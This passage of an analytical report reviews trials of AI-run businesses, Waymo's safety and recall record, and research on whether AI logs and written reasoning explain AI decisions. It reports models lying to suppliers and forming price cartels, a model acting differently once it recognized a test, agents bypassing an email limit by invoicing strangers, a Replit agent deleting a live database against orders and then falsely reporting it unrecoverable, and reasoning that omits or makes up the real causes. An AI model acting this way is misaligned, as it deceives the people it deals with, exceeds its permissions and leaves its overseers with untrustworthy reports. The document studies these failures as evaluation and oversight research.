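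Terra had the steadiest results of the top ten models, but an owner would rarely prefer it. Suppose an owner needs $7,000 at the end of the year. If the ± figures are standard deviations and balances follow a bell curve, Terra would fall short in about 18% of years and Opus 5 in about 2%, because Opus 5's higher average more than makes up for its larger swings. These percentages are rough because each model had only five runs.

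Only the original version of Vending-Bench has a human baseline. That baseline was $844, while leading models earned thousands of dollars on average, according to IntuitionLabs. Andon has since changed the scoring and made the suppliers more difficult, so we cannot compare the $844 baseline with current balances. By contrast, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people ran a theme park in the simulator *Mini Amusement Parks* several times better than the leading language model agents did. The simulator came out in late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Its developer, Skyfall AI, also sells a system that it presents as going beyond the limits of language models, so a large gap between people and language models helps its case.

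A model may also behave differently when it detects that the business is simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, the model treated the event as a possible trick. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. A few weeks later, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales in the trial with real customers. A model's rank in the simulation therefore poorly predicts its performance in a real market.

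### Lies to suppliers, and conduct that changes with the version

Some of the simulated profits came from deception. In July 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* described how Opus 5 invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. The model also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for a GPT model, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games of Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location.

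Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that all three newer models lied to suppliers too. Because models often misremember prices, Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. That supplier matched the false price.

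In a simulation that ends after a year and scores only the bank balance, a lie like this raises the agent's score. Real suppliers might check the claim with each other, stop dealing with the firm or sue, so the balances may overstate what such an agent would earn in a real business. Human buyers also bluff, and Andon did not measure how often people would lie in the same position.

Differences between versions of a model matter more for reproducibility. Andon had used earlier GPT models as its example of good results without misconduct, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. But GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The Claude models, by contrast, improved on price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations, and Opus 5 proposed or joined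 them in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

A firm that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol would thus have increased its average balance by half, to $14,428, and started lying to its suppliers without anyone having decided that it should. Its way of dealing with suppliers was unwritten and depended on the model, so it would have changed even though the machine, the prompt and the products stayed the same.

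### Project Vend and Andon's shop and café

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude agent named Claudius ran a small office shop in San Francisco. In the first phase, a single agent managed inventory, prices and orders for several weeks. The shop lost money, partly because a customer exploited it through a discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it makes Claude, but it reported the failures openly.

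For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius more tools, including one for setting reminders and one for collecting payment before ordering goods. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back.

Taking payment in advance protects the shop even when the agent fails to recognize a dishonest customer, but a manager that is itself a language model may be just as easy to persuade as the agent it supervises, particularly if both run on the same model. No person ran a comparable shop, so we don't know how much an ordinary shopkeeper would have earned from the same customers.

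By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents made all the business decisions, while Andon's staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked them to. The operation therefore still depended on people. Customers who work in AI may be more eager than others to try to trick the agent.

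Andon later opened a shop and a café, which added rent, human employees and perishable food to the trials. An AI called Luna manages the shop, which has a three-year lease and will be the longest of these trials if Andon keeps it going. At the café in Stockholm, a Gemini model lost $6,000 before Andon replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of Andon's AI managers, made 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $5,000) in sales and knowingly lost money on one event for publicity.

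New cafés often lose money at first, and the GPT model took over one that was already open, so the $6,000 loss does not show that Gemini was the worse manager. When Andon replaced Gemini, it removed the decision-maker and kept the café. This kind of selection is hard to find among human firms, and Hannan and Freeman expected an organization to have great difficulty changing anything so central.

A real café can't be run twice from the same starting point, so Andon has started making simulations that begin from a copy of a real business at a certain moment, which it calls digital clones. It could use them to test different models from the same starting point, or to run one model from that point many times. For the results to apply to real businesses, the simulated customers would have to behave like real ones.

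### Invoices to strangers

Results can be much worse when agents have fewer rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models from different developers each got $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. The agents had spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models had cost around $2,800 more, or about $400 per agent.

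Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked software projects for problems. When its email provider stopped it from sending more messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350, because the payment company would email them. In its reasoning, it called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery". Grok 4.5, from another developer, hit the same kind of limit and used the same workaround, sending $81 in invoices. It had also taken hundreds of job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so many offers that one started a public thread to complain.

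Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and canceled the invoices, so we don't know how far the agents would have gone. Other agents did very little, and one was idle for more than 40 hours. The trial had no human participants. Bottleneck was testing other companies' models, but a small laboratory gains attention from spectacular failures. It published the complete records of every run, so readers can check its account.

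The fake invoices are a severe error that an average would hide. In the accounts they appear as zero revenue, the same as for the agent that slept. A real firm that billed strangers could face fraud complaints and lose its payment account. Andon's rule against unsolicited messages may explain why its trial had no similar incident, although its models were also newer.

### Businesses with a human owner who approves decisions

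Skyfall AI buys existing businesses and lets its system, Steve-001, run them. Steve is a network of AI agents that uses a simulation of each business to estimate the effects of a plan before trying it. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

Rules sort each proposed action into one of four levels: the system carries it out, carries it out and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. By the definitions used here, Steve would be operating autonomously on the small refunds and under human review on the larger ones, although Skyfall AI's press release describes the businesses as running autonomously.

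In November 2026, Skyfall had run two businesses on Steve for over two months and a third for a week. Monthly revenue at one of the first two had risen by 127.7%. At the other, according to Stanciuc, revenue was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business, though Skyfall says it has stabilized after five years of decline. The third business was too new to assess.

Skyfall compared each business only with its own past. It measured the first business's growth over a quarter that may include some time before Steve took over. Revenue can also rise while profit falls, for instance if a firm spends heavily on advertising. Skyfall chose which businesses to buy, has investors to satisfy, and announced these results together with a $2 million program to acquire five more startups, so it had good reason to present them favorably. Even if the new management caused all the growth, we cannot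 separate Steve's contribution from that of the owner who approved its main decisions.

During an update of one business's website, two of Steve's agents got stuck. A growth agent repeatedly assigned the task of publishing the update to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back each time. Neither agent took responsibility, and one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent decides when agents disagree.

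Two human employees would probably have settled this in a short conversation, though departments in human firms also pass unwanted work back and forth. Steve's solution applies to every later dispute, while an informal agreement may last only as long as both employees stay. But a system that keeps rewriting its own rules is not very reproducible. Skyfall says Steve records each change, the problem that led to it and its later effects. Such a record would help an investigator reconstruct which rules applied on a given day, but would not make Steve's behavior under the new rules more predictable.

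### Comparison with new human businesses

New businesses run by people often fail too. US government statistics have long shown that about one in five closes within its first year and about half within five years. Some close because the owner retires, sells or finds a better job, so the share that fails financially is smaller.

If closures were spread evenly over the first year, only about 0.2% of new human-run businesses would close in any 77-hour period, and the chance of even one closure among 15 would be about 3%. That all 15 of Andon's businesses still had money left is therefore almost no evidence of their ability to survive. Their lack of profit is also weak evidence of failure, because many human-run businesses that later succeed lose money in their first week. If a model's businesses each had a 40% chance of making a profit in that time, there would still be about an 8% chance that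 none of its five did.

Suppose 80% of human-run businesses survive a year and 70% of AI-run businesses do. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need to follow about 290 businesses of each kind for the full year. They would also have to give the human founders the same capital, rules and deadline as the AI agents, because founders normally choose when to start and often know their trade, while Andon's agents had to invent a business on the spot.

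None of these real businesses closed because clients or investors abandoned it. Andon ended its trial on schedule, Bottleneck Labs stopped two runs after complaints, and Skyfall bought a business with falling revenue to keep it going. The organizers also paid for the models whether or not the businesses could afford them. An AI-run firm without a sponsor would have to cover that cost from its sales, which none of the agents in the 72-hour and 77-hour trials came close to doing.

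## Service records and serious failures of deployed AI

Trials of AI-run businesses have mostly been too few and too short to show how often serious failures happen. Services that have had customers for years are better evidence. The best-measured is Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis. Its software is not the kind of AI agent that runs a shop, but it operates autonomously on a large scale and can be compared with people driving on the same streets.

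### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles in which | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| an airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
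| anyone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash in this row only once a police report confirms the injury, so a few missing reports could change the figure noticeably.

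The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the areas where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It includes all its own collisions regardless of fault, and it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

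People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The methods come from earlier research, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

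Waymo has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the US government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, though Waymo had only two such crashes there. Overall, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

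Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the reports was subjective. They add that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show that the software drives as well as a careful person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags inflated fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

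Hannan and Freeman cared about variation as well as averages, and Waymo does better than human drivers on this too, because its crash rate varies less between cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Some of the variation in the human benchmark must come from differences in streets and police reporting. Still, a passenger who takes a Waymo in another city faces a fairly similar risk, as we would expect if every car runs the same software.

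### The people who help the cars

These crash rates describe the software together with its remote staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles. They answer questions the software sends when a car meets a confusing situation, but do not watch the cars continuously. The software can use or reject their answers. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that some US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but have done so only in training.

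The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often their cars request help. We can still calculate an upper limit on the help Waymo's cars receive. Seventy remote staff on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, even if the staff were never idle, so the cars must do most of the driving without help.

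When an AI system refers only doubtful cases to a person, the person can add errors. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

### Faults in every car at once

A recall of Waymo's cars usually means a software update or a new limit on where they may drive. Waymo's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describe three faults in detail. In each report, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

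The first fault also involved school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. After the release, a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo recorded the first case on September 22, and police issued 12 citations before the company finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on November 17. Nobody was hit. Tests before the release evidently missed the interaction between the new code and the older feature, which had previously caused no known trouble of this kind.

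People also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. But human drivers do not all start making the same mistake within one month. Waymo installed the correction throughout its fleet in less than two weeks, and no one could correct human drivers that quickly.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. On faster roads, the software lacked a rule that would reliably make the car stop. The same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Of the three failures, this is probably the most similar to human error, since many people have also driven into floodwater.

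The third fault was harder to fix. On April 19, five cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones, as another car had done eight days earlier. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had either failed to recognize the construction or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days, which would be very unlikely if the cars' errors were independent. A human driver might follow the wrong line of cones at night, but seven drivers from one taxi company would be unlikely to do so on the same day.

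Waymo stopped the freeway trips, updated the software and resumed in late June, but the problem came back. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes two more recalls later that month. These covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

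The crash comparisons leave out freeways, so no one could have foreseen this from them. Waymo lost part of its market even though its record on other streets was far better than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues mention two programs that ended after serious failures. Uber's ended after a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. If these cases are typical, selection depends at least as much on an autonomous service's worst failures as on its average performance.

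A fleet can also fail without breaking any rule. When the power went out across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* Stopping when unsure may be safe for one car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block traffic across a city.

### A customer-service record

Records of AI in office work are much thinner. In February 2025, the software company Salesforce reported that an AI agent on its help website had handled 380,000 conversations since the previous October, resolving 84% of them and passing 2% to a person. The agent neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%, or about 53,000 conversations. These customers may have found the answer elsewhere or given up.

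A resolution rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves may look the same in the data as one who received a right answer. If one in 1,000 resolved conversations contained a seriously wrong answer, about 320 customers would have acted on bad advice without changing the published figures. Waymo's errors are easier to count because a crash leaves damage and companies must report it. Salesforce would have to check a sample of answers to learn its error rate, and check its human staff's answers too to learn which were more reliable.

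### A deleted database

An AI agent can make a severe error with a single command. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but according to the records he posted, it erased the live database, which had entries for about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

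His instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing the live database. A separate development database would have prevented this. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate development and live databases automatically. It also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code.

People delete databases too. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late to repair a fault, erased data on the wrong server. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of database changes, a worse loss than Lemkin's. But the engineer had confused two machines, whereas Replit's agent disobeyed an explicit order and then gave a false report about the damage. A person who did that would probably be fired. The false report could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed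 it and not tried to restore the data.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated operations could fail quickly long before they used language models. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, described the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight had been installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When the market opened, the missed server began to run the old function. It kept sending orders because the code that should have counted completed trades no longer worked with it. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks.

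Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and no automatic limit stopped trading when the firm's positions grew too large for its capital. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

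The original mistake was an ordinary human one, but people could not have traded that fast. A trader who misunderstood an instruction might have made a few dozen bad trades before a colleague asked about them, while Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The fault did not involve any run-to-run variation, because the old function did exactly what its code specified. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year. Hannan and Freeman expected changes to an organization's core technology to raise its risk of failure, and Knight is an extreme example.

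### Why rare errors are hard to rule out

A firm would like to know before it removes human review that an AI system will hardly ever do something like this. If the system makes a severe error in a share p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it completes n tasks without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If each task has probability p of a severe error, the chance of seeing none in n tasks falls to 5% when np is about 3. This explains the 3/n limit used earlier for testing a new version of an AI system, which statisticians call the rule of three. A firm needs 30,000 error-free tasks to show, with 95% confidence, that its severe error rate is below one in 10,000. If one severe error occurs, it needs about 47,000 tasks in total.

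A good system can easily fail this test.

| True rate of severe errors | Chance of completing 30,000 tasks without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A system that is twice as good as the standard requires would still fail the test more than three times out of four. To have a reasonable chance of passing with 30,000 tasks, it has to be about ten times as good.

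Even Waymo has not yet shown that it has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but by the rule of three its true rate could have been as high as 0.06, nearly three times the human rate. It would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo has since driven twice that distance, but it does not report fatal crashes separately and says it still has too few miles for a statistical comparison.

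After each update, part of a system's service record no longer applies to the version in use. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, which is reasonable for estimating its overall effect on safety. But miles driven before August 2025 were no evidence about the school bus fault, because earlier releases did not have it. At four million miles a week, a release that stays in use for seven weeks covers 28 million miles. Human drivers would have about six crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so Waymo could notice if a new release were as dangerous as people. They would have only about 0.6 fatal crashes, which is too few for any conclusion about fatal crashes. A firm with fewer customers than Waymo may replace its model before it has learned much about the model's serious errors or the rarer, worse ones.

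The rule also assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. Millions of miles on dry roads may not show how a self-driving car would behave in a flood.

No new employee has completed 30,000 tasks without a severe error either. Employers hire people anyway, partly because they know from long experience how people usually fail, and because one employee's mistake seldom spreads to everyone else. An AI-run firm can make up for some of the missing evidence by limiting the damage from errors, including those nobody has anticipated, for example by capping the size of payments or using a database the agent cannot erase.

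### What incident counts leave out

Most collections of AI incidents count failures without counting uses, so they can't show how often AI fails. From federal crash reports, Teoh and colleagues judged that 89 of Waymo's crashes and 50 of Cruise's, including some with a human supervisor in the car, were serious enough for a person to report. These counts don't show that Cruise was safer, because companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody outside the other companies can know how often their cars crash.

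A count may rise simply because more people use the system. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 of these more serious crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

Even compulsory crash reports need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed cases such as cars under manual control, and 78% of the remaining 736 incidents were too minor for a typical driver to report. Some companies had blacked out the whole description of a crash. In June 2025, the regulator raised the damage threshold for reporting, so later counts could fall even if driving did not improve.

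Public collections of other AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database, rely largely on news stories and voluntary submissions. Reporters are more likely to write about a deleted database than about a thousand slightly wrong invoices, and companies have little reason to publicize embarrassing errors. Lemkin's case is well known because he was posting about his project every day. These collections also leave out failures that involve no AI, such as an engineer's deletion of GitLab's data, so they cannot show whether people would have done better.

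## Tests of whether AI records explain AI decisions

Suppose an AI agent at a bank rejects a loan application, and the applicant complains. The bank may have a log of what the agent read and did. It may be able to replay the decision by running the agent again under the same conditions. It may also be able to explain why the agent rejected the application. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. The bank may have a complete log but no longer be able to run the model, and the agent may reject the application on every replay for a reason nobody has identified.

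### What a log contains

An agent's log typically lists the instructions, the model version, every tool call and its result, the final output, and when each step happened. It may also include human approvals and the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Few human files are this complete. A loan officer's file, for example, contains the application and the decision, but rarely shows which pages the officer read or what the officer looked up and then ignored.

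Software keeps the records needed to explain a decision only if someone sets it up to do so. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed studies of AI agents that trade securities and asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The reviewer would need time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intent or authorization behind each order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of these five. A trading firm may keep better records than a research project does.

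Logs often have gaps in what they record about an agent's memory. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a falsified headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, saves the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares two days later and again two days after that. Unless the log shows when the agent saved the belief and which orders relied on it, an auditor may not be able to trace a later loss to the headline or find every order it affected.

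Logs can also be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on simulated financial tasks. An auditor would most want to examine the cases where an agent's decision changed between runs, but in those cases the software had rewritten the logs and left out what the tools returned. It had also filled in a default decision whenever it could not read the agent's answer, and the logs do not show which decisions were defaults.

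The way a firm organizes its records also matters. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor searched the records of 44 decisions. When the files were ordered by stage of work and linked to each other, it found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43% of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed.

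### Running the decision again

A replay needs the same model version, instructions, tool results and random settings. If an agent rechecks an applicant's bank balance a month later and the balance has changed, a different decision proves nothing about the original one. The bank therefore has to save each tool's results and give them to the agent during the replay. It also needs a plan for handling requests that the agent did not make the first time.

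AI models often give different decisions even when they receive identical requests. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each through two online services. Each of the 14 combinations received 70 requests to judge whether a medical device's documents met a requirement, with every request repeated five times a day on two days. All 14 gave varying answers to at least one request, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for example from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". Within one day, Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's service changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and cited different passages as evidence on 23.

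Suzuki also built a system that ran an open model on its own hardware. It reproduced all 776 assessments exactly after interruptions, on another day, and on a second machine of the same type, but 34 verdicts changed on a different type of graphics processor. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has repeated this result.

Once a provider withdraws a hosted model version, often at a few months' notice, nobody outside the provider can replay its decisions. Device makers must keep their technical documents for at least ten years, so one that used a hosted model would eventually have only the stored outputs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that stored outputs can be enough to trace a result if the firm also kept the inputs, tool interactions and checks that led to it.

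A successful replay can also be weak evidence. If an agent rejects an application on 90% of runs and approves it on 10%, the original decision and a single replay will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An agent may also reach the same decision but take different actions. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, three runs all ended with a decision to quarantine a suspicious record, but the agent called the tool that alerts a person in only one of them.

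Still, nobody can replay a loan officer's decision even this well, because the officer remembers the first one.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions the real cause

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. Researchers usually test this by adding a cue to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue. In an early experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues such as a pattern in the position of the answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them.

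In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hints, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning showed this 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 70% of them, with rates from 40% to 90% depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, higher than in the earlier experiment, so the results do not show that newer models are more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, and the test for acknowledgment was broader. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate to 83%.

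A keyword search found the hint in the reasoning about 88% of the time but in the final answer only 29% of the time. A firm that stores only its agents' answers therefore loses much of the evidence. Keeping the reasoning doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found no acknowledgment in either place in 11.8% of cases.

AI agents get much of their information from tools, which seems to make the problem worse. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 open-weight models that were given information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the user's emails. When the models tailored their answers to the preference, every model disclosed this tailoring less often if the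 information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the problem.

These experiments planted the information, so they may not show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary work. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead varied realistic details in job, loan and university applications. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the same debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The model judged each version only once, so some of those decisions probably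 changed by chance, and in those cases its reasoning correctly omitted religion.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Every explanation leaves something out. A loan officer who cites an applicant's debts, for example, does not list everything else in the file. But an auditor needs to know about any factor whose absence would have changed the decision, and the hints in these experiments generally were such factors.

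### Asking the agent afterwards

A bank could also ask the agent later why it rejected the application. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works by inserting a reason into a model's reasoning. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted the thought that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists without an insertion and in 7% to 44% with one. The researchers then asked why the name was missing.

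| Model | Gave the inserted reason when it was plausible | Gave it when it was extreme ("I hate humans") |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 1% |

Otherwise the models typically made up a different reason, such as including a variety of fields. Models may report an inserted thought less accurately than one they produced themselves, and their training may make them less likely to repeat hateful statements.

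*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that models also justified choices they had made at random. When the text already contained a choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason. A firm should therefore have its agents record their reasons before acting, although the experiments with hints show that these reasons can be incomplete too.

### Looking inside the model, or changing the case

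Interpretability methods try to explain a model's behavior from the numbers it computes internally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools. An AI agent read a conversation with a model and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models, so they may help auditors look for hidden faults, but there is little evidence yet that they can explain an ordinary decision. The main tests used two fairly small models, and the tools might do better on others.

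Karvonen and colleagues found causes more directly by changing the prompt and running the model again. In 26 of 30 runs, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short piece of code did. When they replaced the misleading names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 runs. An AI agent can carry out a whole investigation like this for one or two dollars.

A bank could test why a model rejected an application by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model. The result would not depend on the model's stated reasons, but the bank would need access to the version that made the decision.

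### People who explain choices they did not make

People's explanations often don't match the real causes of their decisions either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 report by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they cited differences in the stockings instead. Psychologists call this confabulation. Patients who confabulate after a brain injury believe what they say, so they are not lying (*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, 2026).

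In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who chose the better of two AI-written answers, and they missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted the claim in at most 1.5% of trials, but their input still included their earlier reply, while the people had no record to check. When the earlier reply gave the choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

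These experiments involved unimportant choices. A loan officer who applies written criteria may explain a rejection more accurately, but the officer's reasons may still be incomplete.

### Whether a fluent explanation is enough

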